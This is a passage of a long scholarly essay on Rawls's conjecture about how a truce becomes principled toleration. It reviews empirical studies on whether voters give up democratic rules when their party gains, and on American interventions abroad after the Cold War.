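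The lessons people draw from the past may matter more than the past itself. In *The Shadows of the Past*, Israelis who believed that their group was a perpetual victim had more aggressive attitudes towards Palestinians, while those who feared that their group might itself become a victimiser had less aggressive ones. In *Collective Victimhood Beliefs and Conflict-Related Attitudes* (2025), Kljajic, Shelef and vanderWilden pooled 745 estimates from 103 articles and found a similar split. Stories in which other groups have suffered too may reduce support for conflict, while stories in which only one's own group has suffered may increase it.

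Experiments in that analysis showed consistently smaller effects than surveys did, so some of the link in the surveys probably exists because hostile people are more likely to see themselves as victims. *Re-evaluating the Impact of Collective Victimhood on Conflict Attitudes* (Shelef and vanderWilden, 2025) combines a natural experiment based on Israel's Holocaust Memorial Day with a survey experiment and a panel study. The results suggest that brief reminders of past suffering change attitudes less than researchers had assumed.

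Suffering persecution may therefore affect people differently from inheriting stories of it. This would fit the Roman case, since few Christians under Theodosius had been persecuted by pagans, but they had grown up with stories of the martyrs.

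## How a truce might grow into a principle: Rawls's conjecture and its critics

Roger Williams and William Penn held their principles before they had any power. Most people who live peacefully beside faiths they reject have never had to argue for toleration from exile or prison, so if they value it, they must have learned to. Rawls thought they could learn this by living under a truce. He expected critics to call an overlapping consensus utopian, arguing that nothing in politics or psychology would produce one. He answered with a conjecture about how people could come to believe, over several generations, in a settlement first accepted only to stop a war.

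In the earlier sum, *v* + *c* > *g*, Rawls's conjecture is that *v*, the weight on the other side's freedom, rises while *c*, the expected loss from resistance, keeps the peace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *g* is 10 and that *v* starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 for every year of successful coexistence. After 56 years, the time French Protestants kept their legal worship without fortresses, *v* is 5.6. The truce then survives any shift of power that leaves *c* above 4.4, but *v* alone is enough only after a century. If coexistence also makes suppression less attractive, so that *g* falls by 0.05 a year, *v* alone is enough after 67 years. For toleration to last, commitment has to grow faster than the balance of power decays. Rawls's critics doubt that a truce makes *v* rise at all, or think that philosophers should stop hoping for it.

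### From grudging acceptance to allegiance

Rawls's conjecture begins with people who accept liberal principles reluctantly, as the only alternative to endless civil strife. Even at this stage he requires more than a ceasefire. The institutions must already guarantee certain basic rights, give them priority over the general good and over any ideal of how people should live, and ensure that everyone has the means to use them. He doesn't explain how people who want to suppress one another come to set up such institutions, and attributes it to "various historical events and contingencies". Few early truces would meet these conditions. The Edict of Nantes kept Protestant worship away from Paris, and the Peace of Augsburg left out the Calvinists.

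The next step depends on how loosely people hold their wider beliefs. A person's political principles may follow from her religion, may merely be compatible with it, or may contradict it, and Rawls thinks most people have never worked out which. He calls this "slippage". A Catholic can come to like living under a law that leaves Lutherans alone without first settling whether her church's teaching permits it. If she later notices a conflict, she may revise her understanding of the teaching instead of turning against the law. This would not work on someone who has deduced from his creed that rulers must repress heresy.

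The institutions also have to work well for a long time. Good ones settle the content of basic rights once and for all, so no group has a reason to keep old quarrels alive in the hope of reopening the question when it is stronger. The reference date of 1624 did something like this for German church property. Good institutions also give citizens a shared way of arguing, based on common sense and uncontroversial science, so each side can check the other's reasoning. Rawls thinks people who live under such institutions tend to become fairer and readier to compromise.

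The psychology behind this is reciprocity. Rawls (2001) argues in *Justice as Fairness* that people who think an arrangement fair are willing to do their part if they are reasonably sure that others will too. When they see others deliberately doing theirs, they come to trust them, and the trust grows as cooperation keeps succeeding. This seems hard to apply to a truce, since each side knows that the other is complying out of self-interest. Rawls answers that people first become attached to the institutions. They notice the good that the institutions do and begin to keep the rules willingly, which gives their neighbours real good faith to respond to.

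In his 1987 essay, Rawls moved directly from truce to overlapping consensus. In *Political Liberalism* (2005, first published in 1993), he added a stage between them, which he called a constitutional consensus. People at this stage accept basic political rights and democratic procedures as principles, so they no longer ask at every election whether keeping to them benefits them. But they share no deeper idea of what the rights are for, and their agreement covers little beyond the procedures of democratic government.

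Political argument is supposed to move the groups closer to a shared principle. A group that wants to win a vote has to persuade people outside its own faith, so it must look for reasons they could accept. Judges need some view of what vaguely worded rights protect in order to apply them to new cases. Procedures alone also leave large questions open, such as how far freedom of conscience extends outside politics. As groups deal with these questions, they gradually work out a shared idea of citizens as free and equal. This requires free public debate. It also requires that groups need one another's votes, because a group with a permanent majority could win without persuading anyone else.

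Rawls thought that personal acquaintance might help to change religious doctrine too. He wrote that it is "difficult, if not impossible, to believe in the damnation" of people with whom one has long cooperated on fair terms. Biberach's Capuchin friar still believed in the Lutherans' damnation after his church had shared a building with them for well over a century. But the Catholic Church as a whole changed its teaching in 1965, when the Second Vatican Council declared that every person has a right to religious freedom. John Courtney Murray, an American Jesuit who helped to draft the declaration, had argued for years that Catholics could accept the American constitution on principle. In the 1950s his superiors had told him to stop writing about the subject.

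The Catholic Church's change of doctrine on religious freedom is probably the best historical case for the conjecture. The Church had taught rulers to repress error, and it revised that teaching after many of its members had lived well under liberal institutions. It also had other reasons, since communist governments were persecuting Catholics in Eastern Europe and a general right to religious freedom was useful there.

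If people simply stop believing that their neighbours are damned, though, they lose much of their objection, and what remains is closer to indifference than to toleration. That would protect Lutherans from Catholics but not the next group that people find abhorrent. For the process Rawls describes to produce toleration in the full sense, some of what people learn has to apply to those they still think are wrong.

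### Whether a truce can start the process

Dees thinks Rawls passes over the hardest part, which is how the move from truce to principle begins. After a religious war, each side knows that the other stopped fighting only because it could not win, so each has reason to distrust the other. Given what French Catholics and Huguenots believed about salvation, no argument from their own premises would have led them to value toleration.

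Dees concludes that they needed a conversion. He means a change of values that depends crucially on some outside cause, not only on reflecting on what one already believes. The change need not be dramatic. A Catholic could still hope for a wholly Catholic France, as long as he came to rank peaceful cooperation well above that hope and accepted persuasion as the only proper way to bring it about.

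England looks like a counterexample, because toleration did take hold there. The Toleration Act of 1689 gave freedom of worship only to Protestants who believed in the Trinity, but Parliament never revoked it and slowly extended toleration to others. Dees considers whether English institutions explain this and finds that each helps only after many people are already tolerant. Representative government gives the majority a voice, and during the "Popish Plot" scares of the 1670s the majority used it against Catholics. Markets reward people for dealing with strangers, but a white restaurant owner in the segregated American South who seated black customers would have lost his white ones.

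Dees gives more credit to luck. England had kings who wanted toleration, and it had so many sects that each needed some tolerance from others. Dees quotes Voltaire's remark that two religions would cut each other's throats, while thirty live in peace. Above all, Anglicans and Dissenters had a common enemy in Catholicism and Louis XIV. They learned to trust each other by working together against Louis, and this trust led to toleration. English toleration, Dees writes, had "at its very core a worm of intolerance". He adds that an alliance of this kind can outgrow its origins, as children grow up thinking of the other group as people on their side.

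A defender of Rawls can accept most of this history. Reciprocity is supposed to begin only among people who think the terms fair, and neither side in France did. The Edict of Nantes also failed to settle rights once and for all, since Louis XIV spent twenty years narrowing them before he abolished them. France therefore never met the conjecture's conditions, and its failure is weak evidence about what happens where they are met. But if most truces after religious wars also fail the conditions, the conjecture explains the growth of toleration in only a few lucky countries, which is close to what Dees believes.

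Rawls and Dees also disagree less about the mechanism than it first appears. In Rawls's story, believers become attached to the institutions first and adjust their doctrines afterwards. Experience changes their values before any argument does, so this would count as a conversion by Dees's definition. They disagree about whether living under a truce is enough to cause such a conversion.

Evidence from France gives Rawls a little support. Dees reports that where Catholics and Protestants were roughly equal in number, they often shared out public offices and agreed to use the same cemeteries, and their children intermarried without much trouble. Fear of the other side would explain why they shared offices, but it explains the marriages less well.

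### Settling for peace

The British philosopher John Gray thinks Rawls was wrong to seek consensus. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he argues that human beings can flourish in many incompatible ways, and that reason cannot rank these ways of life. People who agree on a list of basic liberties will still disagree when two of those liberties conflict, and they can settle the matter only by appealing to values they do not share. Gray therefore thinks the goal of politics should be a modus vivendi, in which different ways of life, including some that are not liberal, coexist peacefully.

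Rawls has a partial answer, because he asks only for agreement on political principles. Gray's point about colliding liberties still applies to hard cases, such as when freedom of speech should give way to privacy. It matters less for the cases early modern minorities worried about, since banning a peaceful church does not involve a hard choice between two liberties.

Unequal power creates a bigger problem for Gray, because a conqueror can also bring peace. A side that wants only to avoid bloodshed has a good reason not to start a bloody war, but no such reason to leave a church open if it could close it without violence. Gray would not accept that outcome, because he thinks any legitimate regime must meet certain minimum standards, which include protecting minorities. But these standards are moral limits, so the weaker side would depend on the stronger side's belief in them, just as it would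 under Rawls's consensus.

Other defenders of modus vivendi allow for moral motives from the start. The political theorist John Horton, in *Realism, Liberal Moralism and a Political Theory of Modus Vivendi* (2010), drops the assumption that the parties act only from self-interest. The settlement must keep order, and the parties must accept it rather than simply be subdued, but they may accept it for any mixture of reasons, including moral ones. Fabian Wendt argues in *Compromise, Peace and Public Justification* (2016) that peace is morally valuable in itself, so people can have moral reasons to accept institutions they think less than just. Someone who leaves a heretical church alone because a religious war would be a terrible wrong is acting on a moral reason, even if she thinks the church has no right to be there.

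These accounts and Basu's defence of self-interested stability suggest, for different reasons, that truces are sturdier than Rawls allowed. In the narrow sense of modus vivendi used here, a person who refuses on moral grounds to break the peace has already gone beyond one. She would refuse to start a bloody war even if she were sure to win it, so her restraint survives some large shifts of power.

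It is less clear that it would survive a shift so complete that one side could suppress the other without violence, because her reason was that war is wrong, and there would be no war. Horton's requirement does better here, because people whose church the government has closed by decree have not accepted anything. But a group with no alternative may agree to almost any terms, and his requirement protects such a group only if the stronger side cares whether the group agreed freely.

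### Evidence from people who have lived under democracy

Surveys can test one part of Rawls's conjecture, that people come to support liberal institutions by living under them. Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues (2024), in *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support*, used surveys from 110 countries. Their main index combines about 343,000 people's answers to four questions, on democracy, strong leaders, army rule and government by unelected experts.

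They counted how many years each person had lived under democracy since the age of six. They then asked whether an age group with longer experience of democracy supported it more than other age groups in the same country, than people of the same age elsewhere, and than the same group did in earlier or later surveys. They made these comparisons because democracies and dictatorships differ in many other ways, so simply comparing the two would prove little.

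Ten more years of democracy raised support by about 4% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). The effect is reliable but modest. People who had finished secondary school scored about 20% of a standard deviation higher than those who had not, a difference that would take roughly fifty years of democracy to match.

Nearly all of the effect came from years when the democracy was doing well. Ten years without a bad slump raised support by about 4%, ten years of low corruption by 4.5%, ten years without armed conflict at home by 5%, and ten years without unusually low government spending by 8%. Years under a failing democracy had little or no detectable effect, and successful dictatorships did not win people over in the same way.

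This fits Rawls's view that the institutions have to work before people become attached to them. The fit is weakest for peace, the main benefit in his account. On the main index, the gap between peaceful and conflict years could be due to chance.

Nobody assigned people to democracies at random, so other social changes might explain the result. Acemoglu and colleagues tested for this in several ways. How democratic a country was in the ten years before a person's birth had no effect on her views. Immigrants in Western Europe showed a similar pattern based on how democratic their home countries had been before they left, though the estimates were less precise. These checks make it fairly likely that the experience of democracy itself matters.

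The result for the years before birth also counts against Rawls's expectation that allegiance would build up over generations. If parents passed on what they had learned, those years should have made some difference, and Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that support for democracy is not a deep cultural trait. Rawls also compared the political virtues to capital, which loses its value unless people keep renewing it, and that comparison fits the data better. If each generation has to learn for itself, *v* will level off at the level people can reach by learning over one lifetime, rather than climb for a century as it did in the invented example.

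Another check used survey questions about whom people would not want as neighbours. Longer experience of democracy had no clear effect on whether they named Muslims, Jews, immigrants or people of another race. Living in a democracy does not seem to make people like groups they disliked before. It may still make them more tolerant, since someone who does not want a Muslim neighbour can defend Muslims' right to worship. But the questions measure only the objection, so we cannot tell from them whether people have become more willing to refrain from acting on it.

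The question closest to the problem of unchecked power was about having "a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections". Of the four parts of the index, opposition to such a leader rose least with experience of democracy, and the rise was barely distinguishable from zero. It rose much more clearly in separate surveys of fourteen Asian countries, but not in Latin America.

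Some evidence suggests that the answers reflect real support for democracy. In countries with a long democratic history, a recession was less likely to lead to a coup or armed conflict where support for democracy was high, a correlation that Acemoglu and colleagues call suggestive.

A recession is a strain, but opposition parties, courts and voters can still resist a government that breaks the rules. Learned support for institutions does not prove that people would keep supporting them after a complete loss of the balance of power. The surveys also measure public opinion, while a decisive advantage might belong to only a few people. Even ordinary voters may give up some of their principles when their own party stands to gain.

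Rawls's account of how trust grows assumes that nobody has such an advantage. Among the conditions he listed in 1987 was the fact that only the oppressive use of state power could end pluralism, and he added that this "presupposes a control of the state no group possesses". The list in *Justice as Fairness* leaves out that remark. The remark matters because reciprocity depends on signs of good faith. Once one side is helpless, its good behaviour is no evidence of its intentions, so it can do little to earn new trust, although the stronger side may keep the trust it already has.

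Rawls's answer to whether the stronger side would still hold back comes from his definition of reasonable persons, who think it wrong to use political power to repress other reasonable doctrines, "should they possess it". This definition shows how someone who had fully accepted toleration would behave, but not how many such people there are. Rawls also accepted that every society will contain some doctrines whose followers can keep to a liberal constitution only as a modus vivendi. So even after generations of successful democracy, a good deal would depend on which group gained the advantage.

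## Whether voters give up democratic principles when their party gains

More than 85% of Americans agree that democracy is better than any other form of government, whatever its problems. But people can agree with this without giving anything up, so we can't tell from their answers what they would do if fair rules got in their own party's way. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) showed Americans pairs of invented election candidates, some of whom wanted to break democratic rules, and worked out how much people would give up to keep such a candidate out of office.

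Rules about elections, courts, protests and the press limit what a governing party can do to people whose views it opposes. A voter who deserts her own party for breaking those rules therefore gives something up to protect her opponents' freedom, although she may also want the same protection for herself one day.

### What it costs to vote for fair rules

In Graham and Svolik's model, a voter likes a candidate less the further his policies are from her own, and less again if he behaves undemocratically. On a single issue, his value to her is

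−*α*(*x* − *y*)² − *δM*.

Here *x* is the policy she wants, *y* is the policy he offers, and *α* is the weight she puts on policy. *M* is 1 if he takes an undemocratic position and 0 otherwise, so *δ* is the penalty for undemocratic conduct. Every voter in the basic model has the same positive *δ*, so they all dislike undemocratic conduct and accept it only when they care more about something else.

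Suppose that one of two candidates takes an undemocratic position. Voters roughly midway between the platforms lose little by switching, so they choose whichever candidate keeps to the rules. Voters further out choose the candidate closer to them, whatever he has done. The band of voters who put democracy first has a width of

*δ* / (*α* × the gap between the candidates' platforms).

On a policy scale from 0 to 10, with *α* = 1 and *δ* = 4, the gap between candidates at 4 and 6 is 2, and the band runs from 4 to 6. If voters are spread evenly along the scale, a fifth of them are in the band and put democracy first. If the candidates move out to 3 and 7, the gap doubles to 4 and the band halves, running from 4.5 to 5.5. Only a tenth of the voters are then in it, and fewer still would be if most voters stood near the two ends of the scale.

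A voter at 5.8 is in the first band but not the second. When the candidates stand at 4 and 6, she would lose 3.2 in policy terms by abandoning an undemocratic candidate on the right. That is less than the penalty of 4, so she abandons him. When they stand at 3 and 7, she would lose 6.4, so she stays with him, though she objects to his conduct as much as before. Voters who start to excuse more violations may therefore care about democracy as much as ever, but have to give up more on policy to defend it.

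### Sixteen choices between two candidates

Graham and Svolik ran their experiment in August and September 2018. Each of 1,691 people made sixteen choices between two candidates for a state legislature. The candidates' age, race, job, party and policies varied at random. In many of the pairs, one candidate took an undemocratic position, such as wanting to prosecute journalists, ignore court rulings by judges from the other party, or redraw district boundaries to win extra seats. The other candidate had done something harmless, such as serving on the committee that set the legislature's schedule.

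An undemocratic position cut a candidate's average vote share by 11.7 percentage points, from 50% to 38.3%. But the candidates' features were assigned at random, so many candidates were unlike real politicians, and opponents' platforms were often close together. When Graham and Svolik kept only the more realistic contests, in which a Democrat faced a Republican who was more conservative on both economic and social policy, the loss was 3.5 points. The model predicts a smaller loss in such contests, since voters give up more by switching candidates when party and policy line up.

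Party loyalty had a large effect. A candidate who took an undemocratic position lost 13.1% of the voters in his own party who would otherwise have chosen him, and 34.1% of those who would otherwise have crossed party lines to choose him. Some of this difference could arise because people who cross party lines are already less attached to their candidate.

Graham and Svolik therefore estimated the bias directly, by letting the penalty for a voter's own party shrink from *δ* to *δ*(1 − *π*). A voter punishes both parties equally if *π* is 0 and only the other party if *π* is 1. They estimated *π* at 48.4%, with a margin of error of about 12 points. This means that if a violation counts 10 against an opposing candidate, the same violation counts only about 5 against the candidate of the voter's own party. Democrats and Republicans were about equally biased.

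Respondents mostly knew that the practices they were excusing were undemocratic. Graham and Svolik had asked them to rate the same practices one to three weeks earlier, and the vast majority had rated the practices undemocratic. Respondents also punished candidates more for extramarital affairs or underpaying taxes than for violating democratic principles.

The violations were deliberately modest. All were things American politicians had tried, and several were legal. We can therefore infer little from the results about how voters would treat a candidate who proposed to abolish elections.

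### An assault on the eve of an election

In May 2017, on the evening before Montana's special election for its US House seat, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter who was asking him about health care. Election officials had already received more than nine in ten absentee ballots, so the voters who cast them could not react to the news. Graham and Svolik compared the change in the Republican vote since November 2016 among absentee voters with the change among election-day voters. If the vote would otherwise have changed equally in both groups, the difference between the two changes measures the effect of the assault.

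The assault reduced Gianforte's share of the election-day vote by about 3.6 points in 87 precincts across five counties. Voters in politically moderate precincts punished him, but those in heavily Republican precincts did not, and he won the seat by six points.

This result comes from a real election, so it is more convincing than one from another hypothetical contest. But it is a poor test of voters' commitment to democratic principles, because some may simply have disliked the candidate's temper.

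### Europe, and voters with other ideas of democracy

European studies also find that party matters more than democratic conduct. *Identity, Partisanship, Polarization* (2022), from the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, reports a similar candidate experiment. Left-leaning voters penalised undemocratic behaviour by an average of 4.8 points, whereas belonging to a voter's preferred party gained a candidate 36 points. The foundation's fairly charitable explanation is that voters may stick with an undemocratic candidate because they expect his party to keep him in check.

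*Subverting democracy in the name of democracy* (2026) describes experiments in Poland and the United States in which people were more tolerant of an attack on democracy when their own party proposed it. Defending the attack as good for democracy persuaded few people. In Poland, this defense slightly raised support among supporters of the party proposing the attack, while respondents in the more realistic American experiment mostly resisted it.

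The basic model assumes that everyone has the same *δ*, which is too simple. A Polish study covered in PsyPost's *Why do voters support candidates who undermine democracy?* found that voters committed to liberal democracy punished violations, while those who saw democracy as majority rule or leaned towards authoritarianism hardly did. *Young People Punish Undemocratic Behaviour Less Than Older People* (Frederiksen, 2023) bases the finding in its title on five studies in ten countries. This age difference fits Acemoglu and colleagues' finding that support for democracy grows with years spent living under it, though generations may also differ for other reasons.

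Averages over many experiments can be misleading. Scoggins (2022), in *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline?*, found that respondents reliably punished undemocratic behaviour overall, but warned that this result obscures an important subset of contests. A voter who already prefers the other candidate gives up nothing by rejecting an undemocratic one, so her choice is weak evidence of her principles.

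### When one's own side holds office

*It's Not Just Trump* (Littvay, McCoy and Simonovits, 2024) uses surveys from 2006 to 2021, under two Republican and two Democratic presidents. Respondents said whether there could ever be enough justification for the president to shut down Congress. About 11% of supporters of the party out of power said there could, compared with about 27% of supporters of the president's party, a difference of 15.8 points.

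The two groups differed by about 10 points when the president's party also controlled Congress, and by about 27 points when government was divided. People were more willing to remove a check on the president when it was obstructing their own side. Still, nearly three-quarters of the president's supporters did not think closing Congress could be justified.

Littvay and colleagues also ran their own surveys on sixteen possible violations of democratic principles, in 2020 under Donald Trump and in 2021 under Joe Biden. Average support for these violations fell by 13.6 points among Republicans and rose by 10.6 points among Democrats. There were exceptions, such as Republicans becoming even more willing to let candidates reject election results after their party had lost the presidency. In both years a majority of respondents rejected every violation except governing by executive order. The respondents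 were volunteers from an online panel, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but *Democratic Hypocrisy and Out-Group Threat* (2022) found the same double standard among people asked to imagine one party or the other in power.

Voters who give up democratic principles when their party gains might be making a calculation, or victory might change how they see their party's conduct. Huang (2026), in *Love Blinds?*, tested the second possibility a few weeks before the 2024 American election. Some respondents read that their party was well ahead in the races for the presidency and both houses of Congress. This made them feel warmer towards their party, and warmer feelings went with seeing measures such as banning protests as more democratic. Another group read the same news and then wrote about something they disliked about their party. Their warmth towards it did not rise noticeably, nor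 did any change in warmth noticeably raise their support for the measures.

Huang concludes that winners come to see their party's violations as legitimate, rather than knowingly trading democracy for other things. But the increase in support that Huang attributes to warmth was only about half a point on a 100-point scale. A real victory may have a stronger effect than a short text, but on this evidence changed perceptions explain only a small part of the gap between winners and losers.

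### Breaking the rules before the other side does

Fear of the other side may explain more. In *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, Braley, Lenz and Adjodah (2023) surveyed 1,973 Americans and found that the more they expected their opponents to subvert democratic norms, the more willing they were to do so themselves. This is Hobbes's problem of anticipation again. *Toward building deliberative digital media* (2024) compares the situation to an arms race between countries that would both prefer peace.

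Graham and Svolik's model shows how this fear can lead voters who value democracy to vote as if they did not. If a voter thinks that only her own candidate will break the rules, she can secure fair government by voting for his opponent. If she thinks both will, the penalty *δ* applies to both candidates and cancels out, so she votes on policy alone, however much she values democracy.

Many people's fears about their opponents' commitment to democracy are exaggerated. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* (2022) reports that Democrats and Republicans both valued democratic principles highly but severely underestimated how much the other party valued them. In *Uncommon and nonpartisan* (2024), Holliday, Iyengar and colleagues found that people overestimated their opponents' support for violating democratic principles, in some cases by four to five times.

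A link between people's fears and their own willingness to cheat does not prove that fear causes cheating, because someone who already wants to break the rules has a motive to believe the other side is worse. To test this, Braley and colleagues ran two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 people, in which they told partisans that their opponents were more committed to democracy than the partisans had thought. The partisans became more committed to democratic norms themselves and less willing to vote for candidates who broke them.

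This is good evidence that some support for rule-breaking is defensive. It also shows that commitment to fair rules depends partly on what others do, as reciprocity does in Rawls's account of how trust grows. A party can exploit this by frightening its supporters about the other side. Correcting the fear works only while the other side really is committed to the rules, as most ordinary Americans seem to be.

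### Evidence that support is firmer

Holliday and colleagues analysed answers from 45,095 Americans between September 2022 and October 2023. Only 18.5% supported censoring media that favour the other party, and 15.7% thought a politician should put party above election rules and the Constitution when a result was in dispute. About 12% supported ignoring court decisions that favoured the other party, and 8.4% supported cutting the number of polling stations in areas that support it. Most people who backed any violation backed only one. Differences between Republicans and Democrats were small, and opinions hardly changed over the year.

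Winning and losing do not always change these attitudes much. Polarization Research Lab's *Election 2024 Report* found that support for norm violations did not change after Trump's victory, and that the median partisan supported none of them before or after. A cross-national study covered by ScienceBlog found that winners and losers differed by perhaps 0.06 points on a five-point scale of support for basic democratic norms. In *Angry losers* (2026), people who were reminded of their party's defeat and of other voters' angry or worried reactions did not become more supportive of norm-breaking or violence.

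Trust in the result did change in 2024. Dartmouth's *Voters’ Views of Their Own Party Shift After 2024 Election* (2024) reports that Republicans' confidence in the outcome rose from 14% to 63%, while Democrats' fell from 28% to 20%. People can thus keep their principles and still change their minds about whether an election was fair, depending on who won. A voter who sincerely opposes cheating may support drastic measures because she believes the other side has already cheated.

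These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Holliday and colleagues counted people who supported a violation, whereas Graham and Svolik counted those who would give something up to stop one, and many people do neither. The Conversation's *Why neutrality isn't neutral when it comes to democracy* reports that only Americans who explicitly opposed an undemocratic practice punished candidates for it, and that nearly two-thirds of Americans were neutral or supportive towards at least one such practice.

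Holliday and colleagues are not especially optimistic about their results. Voters whose representatives had denied the outcome of the 2020 election were no more likely than others to put party above the Constitution, yet they had elected those representatives. Most of the public opposed what these politicians did, but that had not stopped them.

### How far to trust invented elections

Voting against an imaginary candidate has no consequences, so people may appear more principled than they are. The political scientist Incerti pooled experiments on corruption and found that corrupt candidates lost about 32 percentage points in survey experiments but nothing on average in field experiments, which told real voters about real politicians. Some field experiments may have found little because the information was weak or did not reach people. Even so, the large difference suggests that invented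 elections exaggerate how much voters punish misconduct. Graham and Svolik's design reduces this problem by making people choose between several things they want, but the choice is still hypothetical.

Voters can also disapprove of their party's conduct without switching their vote. Aarslew (2026), in *How Violations of Electoral Integrity Undermine Partisan Attachments*, asked Americans to imagine that their own party had won by spreading misinformation or committing ballot fraud. Voting for the other party rose by only 6.4 points, but people's attachment to their own party fell by 28 points on a 100-point scale, and they felt somewhat warmer towards the other side. The effects were smaller for gerrymandering (drawing district boundaries to favour one party).

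A supporter who is disgusted with her party may hurt it by refusing to campaign or by staying at home on election day. But Aarslew gave respondents clear information about what had happened, whereas real violations are usually open to dispute. In *Perceived Democraticness of Parties From Citizens' Perspectives* (2025), Canadians who were reminded of their own party's undemocratic behaviour during the 2022 truckers' protest did not rate its commitment to democracy any lower.

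### How much of this is principle

These studies suggest that people care about fair rules even when their own party breaks them. Graham and Svolik estimate that about half the penalty remains when the offender belongs to the voter's own party. But even the full penalty is usually too small to make people vote for the other side. Democratic conduct accounts for about 18% of the combined weight of conduct, policy and party in their choices. Most voters resemble the invented actors in the middle rows of the first section's table, who give some weight to their opponents' freedom but can still be tempted.

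Even the half that remains may be partly self-interest, since a voter may want the rules to protect her own party when it is in opposition. The experiments cannot separate this motive from concern for her opponents. Littvay and colleagues found that people valued checks on the president more when the other party held the office, which suggests that the motive matters.

Politicians do not seem more principled than voters. Bram (2025), in *Elitism versus Populism*, ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, and found all three groups similarly willing to entrench their own party's power.

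Even a small share of voters who put democracy first can restrain politicians when elections are close. A candidate who expects 52% of the vote and loses 3.5 points for taking an undemocratic position will lose the election, but one who expects 60% will still win comfortably. A penalty of this size could have changed the winner in only 5.1% of races for the US House of Representatives in 2016, and in 15.2% in 2018.

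## How liberal states treat other regimes when no rival can stop them

People who live under a foreign government cannot vote in American elections, so they cannot vote out a president who wants to overthrow that government. Other great powers have more often restrained powerful democracies abroad. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 led to unipolarity, an international order in which one great power has no rival able to balance it. The years that followed are the best recent test of whether a liberal state will tolerate regimes it thinks unjust when it has little to fear from them.

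### Rawls's case for tolerating "decent" regimes

Rawls argued in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) that liberal societies should tolerate some non-liberal societies, which he called decent. A decent society has no aggressive aims and respects basic human rights, including the means of subsistence, freedom from slavery, and enough freedom of conscience that no religion is persecuted. Its judges sincerely believe that the law serves the common good, and its rulers consult every group and give dissenters a proper answer. His invented example, Kazanistan, reserves high political office for Muslims but lets other religions flourish and gives non-Muslims senior commands in the army.

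Rawls thinks liberal governments should not use military, economic or diplomatic sanctions to make a decent non-liberal society change. They should also recognise it as an equal, so his view is a version of Forst's respect conception applied to whole countries. Refusing that respect would cause bitterness, and Rawls thinks a decent society is more likely to become liberal if others leave it to reform itself. He does not extend toleration to "outlaw states", which are aggressive or violate human rights. In grave cases, other countries may intervene by force.

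Rawls thought that truly liberal peoples would have no reason to go to war except self-defence and severe abuses of human rights, since they have no state religion to spread and no wish to rule others. This argument does not depend on the balance of power. He knew that real democracies fell short. The United States had helped overthrow elected governments in Iran, Guatemala and Chile. He blamed these interventions on business interests that acted without the public's knowledge.

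Tan (2005), in *International Toleration*, objects that Rawls has misapplied liberal toleration. At home, a liberal state tolerates illiberal religions but not attempts to replace liberal government, so it is unclear why it should treat an illiberal government abroad as beyond criticism. Tan worries mainly about dissenters. In a decent society, women might be able to object to their inferior position only through male heads of household or religious leaders, so the hierarchy they object to would also control their protest.

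Tan distinguishes judging a regime unjust from forcing it to change. He would have liberal states criticise decent regimes and deny them full recognition without attacking them, which is still toleration in the sense used here.

The dispute shows that *v*, the weight an actor gives to the other side's freedom in the earlier sum, is ambiguous when the other side is a country. A country's freedom could mean its independence from foreigners or its people's freedom from their own rulers. A liberal state that cares mostly about the people's freedom has more to gain from overthrowing the rulers, much as Augustine's concern for the Donatists' souls gave him a reason to coerce them.

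### Why liberal states might become crusaders

John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist, starts his argument in *The Great Delusion* (2018) from the liberal belief that people everywhere have the same rights. This belief gives liberals a reason to care how foreign governments treat their subjects, and he predicts that liberal states will act on that concern when they can. Many liberals also believe that democracies do not fight one another, so they expect each new democracy to make their own country safer. Jervis, Layne and colleagues (2019) debate Mearsheimer's argument in *Roundtable XI-2*, and he replies to them.

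A liberal state with a powerful rival has to put survival first, and may need dictators as allies. Without such a rival, it can follow its beliefs, and Mearsheimer says it will almost always try to turn as many countries as possible into liberal democracies. He expects the attempt to fail because nationalism leads people to resist foreigners who try to remake their institutions. He criticises liberalism only as a foreign policy, and calls it a force for good within countries.

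Michael Desch argues in *America's Liberal Illiberalism* (2007) that liberalism itself contributed to the United States' overreaction in the "war on terror" after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He says it encouraged Americans to spread their values and to see their enemies as a threat that justified illiberal methods. Many people had thought instead that the attacks made the country less liberal.

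Michael Doyle, who did much to revive the idea that democracies keep peace with one another, also noticed how badly they behave towards other states. His *Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs, Part 2* describes their failings with two phrases from Hume, "imprudent vehemence" and "careless and supine complaisance". Liberal states trust each other partly because they regard each other's governments as resting on consent. They do not extend this trust to dictatorships, so the principle that supports peace among democracies can also make them hostile to other regimes. But, as the second phrase implies, they also sometimes do too little, which Mearsheimer's theory does not predict.

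### How often the United States intervened

In *Introducing the Military Intervention Project* (2023), Sidita Kushi and Monica Duffy Toft count almost 400 American military interventions between 1776 and 2019. Half took place from 1950 onwards, and more than a quarter after the Cold War. These rounded figures imply at least 3.4 interventions a year from 1991 to 2019, and at most about 2.4 a year from 1950 to 1990.

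Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025), in *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, found a significant increase in US interventions after 1990, using a statistical model that accounts for the influence of earlier interventions on later ones. This is good evidence that the United States used its military more freely after the Soviet Union collapsed, which is half of Mearsheimer's claim.

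The second half of the claim, that the United States intervened to spread liberal government, needs different evidence, because the count includes threats and displays of force, as well as actions that had nothing to do with changing a regime. The regional pattern over the whole period does not suggest a campaign against the worst dictatorships either. Responsible Statecraft (2022) reports that 34% of the interventions were in Latin America and the Caribbean, where the United States has long been the dominant power, and 14% were in the Middle East and North Africa.

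John Owen's research is closer to the question, because he counts only cases in which a state used force to create or preserve a type of government in another country. In *The Foreign Imposition of Domestic Institutions* (2002), he found 198 such cases between 1555 and 2000. Democracies, monarchies and dictatorships all did this, and they usually promoted their own institutions. In *The Clash of Ideas in World Politics* (2011), he extended the study to 1510–2010 and found more than 200 cases in three clusters. From the 1520s to the 1680s, European rulers imposed Catholic, Lutheran or Calvinist regimes. From the 1760s to the 1850s, republics competed with two kinds of monarchy, and from the 1910s to the 1980s, communism, fascism and liberal democracy competed with one another.

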